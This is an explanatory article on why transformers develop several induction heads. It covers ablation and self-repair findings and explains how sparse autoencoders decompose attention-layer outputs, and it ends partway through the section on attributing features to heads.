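# Why transformers have several induction heads, and what sparse autoencoders reveal about them

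## What is an induction head, and how is a model found to have several?

An induction head is a small component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. When the current word has appeared earlier in the text, the head finds the word that followed it and raises the probability that the same word comes next. For example, after "The kettle boiled. The kettle", it makes the model more likely to predict "boiled". Induction heads develop during training rather than being designed in. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic first described them in 2021, in networks small enough to analyze weight by weight.

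Trained models usually contain several induction heads that appear to do the same job, but researchers disagree about how much they duplicate one another. One tool for telling them apart is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an attention layer's output into pieces a person can name. Understanding this disagreement requires knowing what an attention head computes and how researchers decide that a head performs induction.

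### Inside an attention head

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each position it predicts the next token. Every token starts out as a vector, which is a list of numbers. In GPT-2 Small, a 117-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that interpretability researchers still use heavily, each vector has 768 numbers. Each layer in turn reads from the vector through a linear map and adds its result back in, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the original token's vector and everything that earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and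 the softmax function converts them into probabilities.

A standard transformer alternates between attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An MLP layer works on each position separately, so only the attention layers can move information from one position to another. Each attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. GPT-2 Small has 12 attention layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all.

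A head takes the residual stream vector $x_i$ at each position $i$ and multiplies it by three matrices that it has learned in training. The results are a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at an earlier position $j$ (or at $i$ itself) measures how well the two match. A softmax over all these scores yields weights $A_{ij}$ that are positive and sum to one, and the full grid of weights is the head's attention pattern. To say that position $i$ "attends to" position $j$ just means that $A_{ij}$ is large. The head then averages the value vectors with these weights and maps the average back into the residual stream:

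$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j, \qquad h_i = W_O z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the head's output before multiplication by the output matrix $W_O$, which determines the directions in the residual stream that the head writes to. In GPT-2 Small, $z_i$ is a vector of 64 numbers. The sparse autoencoders in later sections work on these $z$ vectors.

The four matrices fall into two pairs. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ affect the result only through the attention pattern, which determines where the head copies from. Elhage and colleagues call this pair the QK circuit. $W_V$ and $W_O$ form the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to and how that changes the prediction. The two circuits are separable in that holding the attention patterns fixed at their recorded values makes every head's output a linear function of its input. Two heads can therefore have nearly the same QK circuit and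 quite different OV circuits, or the reverse, so calling two heads the same means claiming that both circuits match.

### Two heads and one repeated sentence

If each word and the full stop is one token, the kettle sentence has six positions: The (1), kettle (2), boiled (3), the full stop (4), The (5), kettle (6). At position 6, the model has to predict the token at position 7.

A single first-layer head cannot do this by induction. It would have to attend to position 3 *because* "kettle" comes just before it, but in the first layer the key at position 3 depends only on "boiled" and its position. Some earlier component has to move the information about "kettle" to position 3.

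A previous-token head does this. Its QK circuit puts nearly all the attention at each position on the position just before, whatever the words are. At position 3, the head attends to position 2, and its OV circuit writes something that amounts to "preceded by *kettle*" into the residual stream at position 3. The head does the same at every position, so position 2 carries "preceded by *The*" and position 4 carries "preceded by *boiled*".

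The induction head sits in a later layer. At position 6, its query encodes "kettle". Its key matrix reads the part of the residual stream where the previous-token head wrote, so the key at position 3 also encodes "kettle". Position 2 contains the word "kettle" itself, but its key encodes "The", so it gets little attention. Most of the attention goes to position 3, where the key matches the query. The OV circuit then reads "boiled" from that position and writes a vector that raises the logit of "boiled". The same process happened one step earlier at position 5, where the second "The" matched position 2 and promoted "kettle". Elhage and colleagues found that when the text has no earlier match, the head attends to the first token and adds almost nothing.

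They worked this out in a two-layer transformer without MLP layers, which is about the smallest model that can have induction heads. A single previous-token head in the first layer supplied the keys for several induction heads in the second. But Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, replicated the finding in two-layer models and often saw just one head of each kind. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) includes his comments alongside its own results.

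Scherlis also tested the A-B-A account and found that it explains most, but not all, of what an induction head does. He replaced a head's attention scores with idealised ones and measured how much of the increase in loss from deleting the head this avoided. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token avoided 99% of the increase. For the induction head, a simple rule (attend to exact matches of one token, otherwise to the first token) avoided about 65%, and letting the rule match on two tokens avoided a further 10%.

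A second way to build the circuit produces the same attention pattern. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that an earlier head attends to previous copies of the current token and copies their position, and that the induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there.

More recent theory has begun to explain why training produces the circuit. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, 2025) proved that when a modified transformer is trained on a minimal copying task, its parameters stay within a 19-dimensional subspace. In their experiments, only three of those dimensions accounted for the appearance of an induction head, and the time until it appeared grew with the square of the context length.

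### Three ways to test a head

The circuit can be read from the weights in a two-layer model without MLPs, but this quickly becomes too complicated in larger models, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour instead. A head counts as an induction head if, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). The tokens are random because in ordinary text a head might attend to "boiled" merely because kettles often boil, whereas in a random sequence it can rely only on the repetition.

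The induction score puts a number on the first property. It is the average attention that a head pays to the token which induction says comes next. Olsson and colleagues used 25 random tokens repeated four times. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, draw 50 random tokens and repeat them once, which makes 100 positions. The token at position 51 is then a copy of the one at position 1, so induction points it to position 2; position 52 should look to position 3, and so on to the end. With $A_{ij}$ again for the attention that position $i$ pays to position $j$, the raw score is

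$$S = A_{51,2} + A_{52,3} + \dots + A_{100,51}$$

Yin and Steinhardt divide this by the total attention, so the score falls between 0 and 1, and average it over 1,000 such sequences. Induction heads stand out clearly on such tests. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports scores from 0.869 to 0.978 across eight small open models, compared with about 0.011 for a random head.

However, the induction score measures only the QK circuit. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that attend to the right token but lower its logit. These heads would pass a test based on the induction score alone, so the definition also requires a head to raise the token's logit. A high score on random tokens also doesn't establish what the head does on real text, where it may well have other functions. The usual test also reveals little about how long a match the head needs. In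 a block of 50 tokens repeated once, 49 of the 50 positions in the second copy have a match at least two tokens long, so a head that responds to a single matching token and a head that needs two will get almost the same score.

Ablation instead tests whether the model depends on a head. The experimenter replaces the head's output with zeros, with its average over many texts or with its value on some other input, and measures how much worse the model predicts. Yin and Steinhardt prefer the average, since zeros can push later layers into states unlike those that occurred in training. Olsson and colleagues used zeros but held all attention patterns at their original values, so that removing a head did not also change where later heads attended. The result is hard to interpret without a comparison. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) compares deleting induction heads with deleting the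 same number of random heads. *Reading Without a Reader* reports that in Pythia-70M, a small open model, deleting the best induction head lowered a copying measure by 1.41 points, while deleting the MLP in the same layer lowered it by 2.16.

Researchers rely on ablation because it gives causal evidence, but it measures the effect of removing one head while all the others stay in place. If two heads do similar work, the remaining one may compensate for the one removed, and the normalisation step before the logits can rescale what is left. Olsson and colleagues point this out. A head with a tiny ablation effect could be useless, or it could be one of two good copies, and ablating heads one at a time cannot distinguish these cases. Ablation can also make a head seem more important to induction than it is, because removing the head may shift the input of an MLP layer and break something unrelated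 to induction.

Direct logit attribution measures a head's direct effect on the output without deleting the head. Apart from that same normalisation step, the logits are a sum of contributions from every component that writes to the residual stream, so multiplying one head's output by the unembedding shows how much that head adds to each token's score. The method misses any effect that passes through later layers. Olsson and colleagues describe an example from a 13-billion-parameter model. When the same sentence appears in English, French and German, one head attends to the word in the earlier language that corresponds to the next word due. Its prefix-matching score was 0.85, but its copying score, which relies on the direct path, was 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1. They guess that later layers have to process the head's output before it becomes a prediction.

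### What Olsson and colleagues found in 2022

The researchers applied these tests to 34 transformers, including small models of one to six layers, with and without MLPs, and six full-scale models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. Every model with at least two layers formed induction heads, and the larger ones formed many. The heads were in the last layer of the small attention-only models, but mostly in the first half of the 24-layer and 40-layer models. Tom Lieberum, then a student at the University of Amsterdam, applied the same criterion to the public GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models and also found candidates, mostly from the middle layers onward.

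The paper is famous for suggesting that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. It defines in-context learning as predicting late tokens better than early ones, and measures it as the gap in loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction) between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, this gap grew abruptly from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models showed neither change. When the researchers altered the architecture so that each key could blend in the key of the preceding token, which makes induction possible within one layer, one-layer models showed both. Deleting induction heads from small attention-only models removed almost all of their in-context learning.

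Those deletions covered only the small models. For the full-scale models, the authors had just 14 or 15 training snapshots of each, and they graded this evidence as medium and correlational. They stated the claim as a hypothesis, but later accounts have often left out that qualification.

Later work has narrowed Olsson and colleagues' claim about induction heads and in-context learning. In-context learning more commonly means few-shot learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt tested both this ability and the loss gap that Olsson and colleagues measured, using 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Few-shot accuracy depended mainly on a different set of heads, the function vector heads, which carry a compressed representation of the task. When those were left intact, deleting induction heads from models above a billion parameters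 hurt accuracy about as little as deleting random heads. Induction heads mattered more than function vector heads for the loss gap in models above 345 million parameters, though the margin shrank as models grew. Olsson and colleagues were thus largely right about the loss gap, at least in models of moderate size. Other people, for the most part, made the mistake of reading the result as an explanation of few-shot learning.

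### Counting the heads in GPT-2 Small

Researchers name a head by its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from zero, so head 5.1 of GPT-2 Small is the second head in the sixth layer. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) treat layers 5 and 6 as the ones that contain induction heads, and take 5.1 and 5.5 as the two in layer 5. The commonly used list adds 6.9, and sometimes 7.2 and 7.10, which people tend to call "induction-like". Counting only heads in layers 5 and 6 would exclude those last two.

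Whether GPT-2 Small has two induction heads, three or five depends a good deal on the procedure used to find them. Yin and Steinhardt take the top 2% of all heads by induction score. That gives three heads in GPT-2 Small, which has 144, one in Pythia-70M, which has 48, and about twenty in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which has 1,024. This works for comparing groups of heads, which was their purpose, but it fixes the number of induction heads before anyone has measured anything. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* applies the 2% within each layer and ranks heads by a copy score. GPT-2 Small has 12 heads per layer, so 2% would be about a quarter of a head. Rounding up would select one head in every layer, including layers that have no induction head.

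A fixed cut-off on the score avoids this, but the cut-off is hard to choose because heads do not divide neatly into those that do induction and those that do not. Olsson and colleagues describe a continuum with a clear group at the top. The division was sharper in their small models than in their full-scale ones, so the choice of cut-off matters most in the models with the most heads. The test sequence also matters. Kissane and colleagues found that head 5.1 scores low when only one token matches and high when two or more do, so a test built on one-token matches could miss it.

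No reasonable way of counting, though, finds just one induction head in GPT-2 Small, unless it allows only one by design. This is puzzling because the rule "after A, predict whatever followed A last time" applies to any word A, so a single head that carried it out well would cover every case. Kissane and colleagues call the extra heads "seemingly redundant". Each of them could have learned to do something else. Elhage and colleagues supposed that induction heads in their two-layer model had displaced simpler heads, which predict a word from the current word and one earlier word.

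## Are the extra induction heads redundant?

Calling a head redundant can mean three things: that the finished model would predict just as well after the head is deleted, that the head computes the same function as another head, or that training would have produced an equally good model with only one induction head.

None of these claims implies the others. A head may be safe to delete because a different mechanism covers the same cases, even if no other head is a copy of it. A model may need both of two identical heads if each supplies only half of what it needs to produce the right answer. And a model that could have learned a task with one head may instead learn it with eight, none of which does the whole job alone.

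### Why removing one head misleads

A small calculation shows how much ablating heads one at a time can mislead. Suppose only two tokens could come next, and the rest of the model gives them equal logits. One induction head raises the right token's logit by 4 relative to the other token's, and another raises it by 3. The softmax gives the right token a probability of $1/(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is its lead in logits.

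| Heads left in place | Lead in logits | Probability of the right token | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 7 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Only the head that adds 3 | 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 |
| Only the head that adds 4 | 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |

Deleting either head leaves the correct token ranked first, so accuracy does not change. The loss rises by only 0.048 or 0.017 nats, depending on the head. Deleting both raises it by 0.692 nats, more than ten times the sum of the separate effects. The heads' contributions to the logits add, but the probability of the correct token saturates, so either head alone provides most of the reduction in loss.

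The example also doesn't show whether the heads are copies of each other, because two heads with different matching rules would produce the same table on any text where both respond.

An experimenter can instead turn off every head except one to see what that head can do alone. Here the weaker head alone still gives the right token a probability of 95%, although deleting it seemed to make almost no difference.

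### Eight heads on one matching task

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, ran both kinds of ablation on small transformers with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLPs. Each input shows a handwritten character, its label, another character, its label, and then one of the two characters again, whose label the model has to give. The characters come from Omniglot, a standard image collection, and a separate image network with fixed weights turns them into vectors for the transformer. The default version used 50 characters and five labels, which gave 78,400 different training sequences. Because the researchers paired characters and labels at random in every sequence, the model could not memorise which label belonged to which character and had to look back for the match.

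Accuracy stayed near 50% for a while because the model had learned to pick one of the two labels shown, but not which one. It then rose abruptly to 99.99%, and the model also did well on characters and label pairs it had never seen. At the same time, the second-layer heads began to attend to the right label. Singh and colleagues measured this as induction strength, a head's attention to the right label minus its attention to the wrong one. All eight second-layer heads developed some induction strength, but Head 3 did so first and ended up strongest.

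Deleting heads one at a time understates what some of them can do. Deleting Head 3 lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and deleting any one of the other seven had almost no effect. But when only one head was left on, accuracy was 98% with Head 3, 75% with Head 2 and 65% with Head 5, against 50% for guessing between the two labels. Heads with more induction strength did better alone, and this held across five random initialisations. The other seven heads together did about as well as Head 3 alone.

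Singh and colleagues describe the heads as additive. When they turned the heads on one by one, strongest first, the loss fell with each addition. The same happened when they kept Head 3, the strongest, off throughout and began with the next strongest. These results show that every head helps, as the two-head example would suggest. This is slightly weaker than showing that their contributions sum exactly.

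So this network can lose any single head with little effect, but it needs the group. The heads are also unequal, which counts against calling them copies. To test whether they differ in what they copy as well as where they attend, the researchers forced each head's attention entirely onto the right label, so that any remaining errors had to come from the OV circuit. Head 3 then made relatively more mistakes on two of the five labels, while Heads 1 and 5 made almost none on those two. This looks like a slight division of labour. It is only slight because Head 3, with perfect attention, failed on just 58 sequences across all labels.

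The need for separate previous-token heads doesn't explain the several induction heads here, because the connections between the two groups are many-to-many. Three first-layer heads attended to the previous token, and when the researchers deleted them one at a time, only Head 2 seemed to matter much. They then left on one head in each layer, while holding the second-layer value vectors at their original values. First-layer Head 2 could support three induction heads, Head 5 could support two, and Head 1 could support one. Induction Head 3 worked with any of the three. The best pair reached 90%. The previous-token heads therefore mask one another's importance, as the induction heads do.

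### Would one head have been enough?

Singh and colleagues tested whether the network needed several heads in order to learn, which deleting heads after training cannot show. They retrained it from the same initial weights once for each of the eight second-layer heads, with the other seven turned off from the start. Every version reached the same near-perfect performance on the training data, but took somewhat longer than the full network.

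One head is enough for this task. Head 2 scored 75% when the researchers isolated it after training the full network, but it learned the task almost perfectly when it was the only second-layer head in training, even though it started from the same weights both times. Its weakness in the full network therefore reflects what the other heads had already learned, rather than a limit on what it could learn.

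The slower training suggests that the extra heads may exist because gradient descent uses whatever capacity is available to reduce the loss sooner, whether or not the task requires it. Part of the speedup may come from having eight random starting points, which makes a lucky one more likely. Luck can't explain all of it, because Head 3 was the fastest learner of the eight and still learned more slowly alone than the full network did. When the researchers trained Head 3 with any one of the other heads, the loss curve came close to that of the full network. The heads must therefore speed each other up in some way, and adding a single head to Head 3 provides most of the benefit.

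Singh and colleagues also suggest that the heads race to reduce the loss. All of them receive the same training signal, and the one that improves fastest removes much of the remaining loss, leaving the others less to learn from. This fits Head 3, which learned fastest when trained alone and was the strongest in the full network. The other heads fit less well. Head 1, for example, was the second to emerge and the second strongest in the full network, but the third slowest when trained alone. Across the five initialisations, heads that learned faster did tend to become stronger, but this correlation was weaker than the one between a head's induction strength and its accuracy on its own.

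If early heads remove most of the loss, later heads might learn to correct the errors that remain. The researchers call this the "residual heads" hypothesis and test it on the 1,553 sequences that Head 3 alone gets wrong. Heads that had specialised in Head 3's errors should do better on these sequences than they do overall. Most heads do worse. Head 5, for instance, falls from 65% to 56%. The sequences seem to be hard for every head. Small differences in copying errors favour the hypothesis, and the researchers leave the question open.

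### A head that matters without doing induction

Both kinds of ablation take for granted that each head can be judged by itself. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, report a case in which this goes wrong. They also trained two-layer attention-only transformers, this time on rankings. In the relevant experiment, each sequence listed every adjacent pair in a random ranking of images, with a label for which item ranked higher, and then asked about one of the listed pairs. The model can answer by finding the pair and copying its label, and it formed induction heads that do this. (It did not learn to infer the order of items that were further apart.)

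Deleting any single second-layer head except Head 4 again did little harm. Removing Head 4 cut accuracy sharply, even though its induction strength was low. The researchers then kept only Head 4 and one other head at a time, and accuracy was higher when the other head had greater induction strength. They conclude that Head 4 routes essential information while the others do the matching.

It remains unclear what that information is. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so Head 4 cannot feed the induction heads; its output can only combine with theirs. The head kept throughout is also Head 4 in the paper's text but Head 0 in the plot's caption. If the text is right, keeping a single induction head and nothing else would probably have made every induction head in this network look useless. A head's induction strength, the damage from removing it and its performance alone are separate measurements,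 which happened to agree fairly well on the character task but not here.

### Do later components take over?

In the two-head example, the surviving head adds exactly what it added before. But in a deep network, the components after the deleted head receive a different input and may behave differently. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when language models were recalling facts, knocking out one attention layer caused another to increase its effect on the output. The paper describes this as surprising because a model in normal use never has a layer deleted, so robustness to deletion looks like a waste of parameters.

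Researchers now call this self-repair. They measure it as a head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit minus the drop in that logit when the head is removed. If a head directly adds 4 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 3, self-repair is 1. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) applied this measure to each head of Pythia-1B over a million tokens of ordinary text, using the tokens on which that head had the largest direct effect. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete, so removing one still caused a small but noticeable drop in the logit.

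Self-repair can hide the heads responsible for it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studied the circuit GPT-2 Small uses to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Three heads do most of the copying of "Mary", and earlier research had identified eight backup heads. When heads are ranked by the damage from deleting each one alone, the chance that a backup ranks above an ordinary head is 0.60, barely better than the 0.50 expected from a random ranking. Ranking them by how much their importance grows once the three main heads are deleted raises this to 0.94.

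Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that seem to step in when a head is deleted were already counteracting it in the intact model, rather than waiting as redundant spares. Suppose a head adds 4 logits and a later component responds by subtracting 1. Deleting the head removes both effects, so the output drops by 3 logits. An observer who expected a drop of 4 would record 1 logit of repair, although no component has switched on.

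To tell the two accounts apart, they weakened a component's signal by degrees instead of deleting it. They write $\lambda$ for the strength of the signal, with 1 for the intact model, 0 for no information and −1 for the signal of the opposite answer. A spare that switches on when needed should contribute the same amount until the signal falls far enough, and then contribute more. A standing counterweight should follow a straight line,

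$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

where $E$ is the later component's support for the right answer, "own" is the part that does not depend on the weakened signal, and $\gamma$ is negative. They tested this in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true. Of 81 later directions that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In GPT-2 Small's name-copying circuit, seven of the ten heads within reach followed the line, all with negative slopes. The researchers chose the 81 directions because they write words to do with truth, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere, and a line that fits well between −1 and 1 does not exclude every other smooth curve. Still, the result makes it unsafe to infer from self-repair that a model holds spare copies.

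*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) is closer to induction because it deletes retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text. Deleting ten of them from GPT-2 XL produced 0.97 logits of compensation. Just over half of this, 0.51, came from components outside both the deleted set and the set of heads that normally suppress copying, including the surviving retrieval heads. When twenty or more heads were deleted, these components contributed at least twice as much as the reduction in suppression did. Compensation also appeared in Pythia-410M when the researchers kept the heads but rounded their weights crudely to 4 bits. But these results are net changes between two states of the model, so they can't distinguish a component that takes over the lost work from one that had been opposing that work and now opposes it less.

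Self-repair cannot explain what Singh and colleagues found, however this dispute is resolved, because their induction heads are in the last layer, where no later head or MLP can respond when one is removed. The heads make overlapping contributions to an answer that is already nearly certain, which is enough to make each one look dispensable. In a language model, the drop in performance from deleting one induction head reflects both this overlap and self-repair.

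### When theory expects heads to specialise

If several heads start out nearly alike and receive the same training signal, it is not obvious why they should ever come to differ. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, analysed a model simple enough to solve. Each input $X$ is a list of random vectors, one of which also carries a hidden signal, and the model has to return that vector. Each of its $H$ heads consists of a single learned vector $k_h$ that scores the tokens, and the model averages the results:

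$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathrm{softmax}(Xk_h)^\top X$$

The signal is a mixture of several fixed directions, in proportions that vary from input to input. Early in training, all heads move together towards the average signal and are effectively copies of one another. They separate after a time that grows with the logarithm of the vector dimension, then learn the remaining directions in order from strongest to weakest. Whether the heads stay alike therefore depends on whether the data contain further directions to divide among them.

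The model can also have too many heads. With a modified softmax that normalises across all heads together, and a signal that takes a limited number of forms, the error stops falling once there is a head for each form, so any further heads are strictly redundant. With the ordinary softmax, surplus heads can do harm, because each head's attention must sum to one even when it has found nothing, which adds noise to the average. Sagitova and colleagues note that surplus heads are harmless in related models of in-context regression. Induction heads can avoid the problem because, as Elhage and colleagues saw, a head with no match attends to the first token and adds almost nothing. A surplus induction head probably does little harm in a real model, so training puts little pressure on the model to remove it.

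Different attention patterns do not prove useful specialisation, either. *Attention Head Specialization* (Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) studies nearly the same model with varying amounts of training data. With little data, the heads remain alike. Past a critical amount, they specialise in different forms of the signal and the model retrieves the right token more accurately. But when the training penalty on large weights is weak, the heads in an intermediate range of data differ only because each has fitted noise in the training sample, and none has picked up more of the signal than another. Their attention patterns look distinct, but the differences are worthless for prediction. The derivation rests on an assumption from statistical physics that is unproved for this setting, though simulations agree with it. The researchers also trained small BERT models on datasets of different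 sizes, and heads that track grammatical relations appeared rather sharply as the datasets grew.

These theories cover a single attention layer, but an induction head needs two. They explain how heads in general can start as copies and diverge, and they predict more divergence when the data contain more distinct patterns. The character task has very few, because every input requires the same match on a single item. Ordinary text has many more, so the near-duplicates that Singh and colleagues found may exist partly because the heads had little to specialise in.

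### From toy tasks to language models

Several experiments on language models reproduce the contrast between deleting one head and deleting many. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that ablating one induction head barely affected a model's ability to detect a repeated pattern, while ablating more than three effectively ended it. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) zeroed all the induction heads at once, on artificial sequences that the models had to learn from context. Models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance, so either some of its induction heads went undetected or it had another way to do the task. Deleting the same number of other heads had little effect.

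*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) measures how much better GPT-2 Small predicts a block of 128 random tokens the second time it appears. Replacing the outputs of the five commonly listed induction heads with their averages removed 60.8% of this gain. Wang had also grouped the model's heads by how strongly their weights connect them, and one group of 30 contained all five. Ablating the whole group removed 94.7% of the gain, compared with a median of 1.9% for random sets of 30 heads spread over the same layers.

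Wang infers that the other 25 heads contain redundant machinery that tests of single heads miss. That may be right, and it fits the idea that one function can be spread over several heads. But a group chosen by the connections between heads probably also includes heads that pass information to the induction heads. Deleting those would stop the copying even if they did not duplicate it. The safer conclusion is that the five listed heads do not account for all the copying in GPT-2 Small.

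The many-to-many wiring may not carry over to GPT-2 Small. Wang finds that one previous-token head there, 4.11, has the strongest weight connection to the keys of every induction head, which looks more like one-to-many wiring. The comparison is shaky, though, because Singh and colleagues tried a similar weight-based score on their own network and found it much noisier than ablation. The induction heads in that network also depended on first-layer heads for the content they copied, which Olsson and colleagues had not seen to the same degree.

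Language models probably differ most from the toy network in how their induction heads specialise. Some heads may need a longer match than others. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) also distinguishes heads that copy tokens from heads that copy meanings, though the two groups overlap more in some models than in others. The toy task could not have shown either difference, because the model only ever matches one character and copies one label.

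The claim that one head would have been enough is the hardest to test at scale. In the character network, every second-layer head became an induction head, so the researchers knew which seven to turn off before training. In a language model, nobody knows in advance which heads will become induction heads, and if an experimenter disabled the usual ones, others could learn induction instead. The closest evidence is still Scherlis's replication in two-layer models, where training often produced a single induction head even though no heads had been removed.

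## How does a sparse autoencoder decompose an attention layer's output?

To find out whether two induction heads copy different things, a researcher has to interpret each head's output. At every position, an attention head in GPT-2 Small outputs a vector $z$ of 64 numbers, which mean nothing individually. Multiplying the head's value vectors by any invertible matrix and $W_O$ by its inverse could change all 64 numbers without changing the model's predictions. The meaning must therefore lie in directions, which are particular combinations of the 64 numbers, and it isn't obvious from the weights which directions matter.

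A head may also be polysemantic, meaning that it does several unrelated jobs. Kissane and colleagues give the example of head 10.2 in GPT-2 Small. It copies digits from earlier in the text (after "Image 2/8", it helps to predict the 8 in "Image 5/8") and also helps to predict the random-looking characters at the end of web links. When they removed the heads of layer 10 one at a time, removing 10.2 hurt performance the most on both tasks. A researcher therefore can't tell what 10.2 is doing just from knowing that it is active.

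A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is based on the assumption that each activation vector is roughly a sum of a few directions from a long list, and it learns the list from data. The list can contain far more directions than the vector has dimensions. The directions then can't all be perpendicular, but they interfere little when only a few are active at a time. Researchers call this way of storing concepts superposition.

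### From a vector to a few features

An SAE is a small network that learns to reproduce its own input. It takes an activation vector $x$, computes a much longer list of feature activations $f$, and rebuilds $x$ from them as well as it can:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

Each row of the encoder matrix $W_{enc}$ detects one feature. Its dot product with $x$, plus a bias, estimates how strongly the feature is present, and the ReLU function replaces negative estimates with zero to give the feature's activation. Each column $d_k$ of the decoder matrix $W_{dec}$ is the direction for feature $k$. The decoder multiplies each direction by its activation and adds up the results to form the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$, is the part of $x$ that the decoder fails to rebuild.

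A toy case shows how this can work with more features than dimensions. Suppose $x$ has two entries, but the model uses three concepts with directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $d_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$, which are 120 degrees apart. Let the encoder use the same three directions and no biases. If only the first concept is present, with strength 2, then $x = (2, 0)$ and the dot products are 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU removes the negative values, and the decoder returns exactly $(2, 0)$. But if the first two concepts are both present with strength 1, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the SAE activates the right two features at half the correct strength.

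Training adjusts both matrices to minimise a loss with two terms:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k f_k$$

Minimizing the squared error makes the reconstruction accurate. The other term, the L1 penalty, grows with the total activation, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favors sparsity over accuracy. Without a penalty, an SAE with more features than dimensions could reconstruct $x$ in countless ways, most of them meaningless. The decoder directions must also have length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match.

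However, the L1 penalty makes every active feature weaker than it should be. If a single feature with true strength $a$ explains $x$, the loss is $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by penalizing the number of active features instead. It also replaces the ReLU with a JumpReLU, which leaves encoder outputs above a learned threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. In the one-feature case, keeping the feature at full strength now adds $\lambda$ to the loss and dropping it adds $a^2$, so keeping it is better whenever $a$ exceeds $\sqrt{\lambda}$. But the number of active features changes only in jumps, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so the researchers have to train the thresholds with an approximate gradient.

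### One dictionary for the whole layer

Kissane and colleagues used the older recipe, with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, for most of their SAEs. Anthropic researchers had published it in 2023 for MLP layers. To apply it to attention, they had to choose which vector to decompose. They joined the $z$ vectors of all the heads in a layer end to end, before multiplication by $W_O$. GPT-2 Small has 12 heads per layer, so this gives

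$$z_{cat} = [z^0, z^1, \dots, z^{11}]$$

with $12 \times 64 = 768$ entries. The superscript is the head's number, and all the vectors belong to the same token position.

Joining the heads' output vectors before $W_O$ lets a single SAE find features that several heads write together and show which heads wrote them. Training a separate SAE for each head would have been simpler, but it would split any feature that two heads write together into two entries with no visible connection. An SAE on the layer's final output, after $W_O$, could find shared features but couldn't show which heads wrote them, because $W_O$ adds all the heads' outputs together in the same 768 dimensions.

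Since $W_O$ is a linear map, Kissane and colleagues expect the same features before and after it. This is plausible, but training doesn't guarantee it. The SAE minimises the squared error in $z_{cat}$, where an error counts in full even if $W_O$ then shrinks it to almost nothing.

Heads do share some features in practice. Kissane and three colleagues had tried the method earlier in 2024 on GELU-2L, a two-layer model with MLPs, and described the results in *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs*. One feature they found is active in questions that begin with "Which", and several heads contribute to it. The three that contribute most all draw mainly on the word "Which". They aren't exact copies, because in a text with two occurrences of "Which", one head attended mostly to the more recent one and another attended about equally to both.

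### Which head writes a feature?

Each decoder direction $d_k$ has the same layout as $z_{cat}$. Its first 64 entries rebuild the output of head 0, the next 64 rebuild the output of head 1, and so on. The length of each slice therefore indicates how much of the feature comes from that head. Kissane and colleagues define the head attribution of feature $k$ to head $h$ as that slice's share of the total:

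$$s_k^h = \frac{\lVert d_k^h \rVert}{\sum_g \lVert d_k^g \rVert}$$

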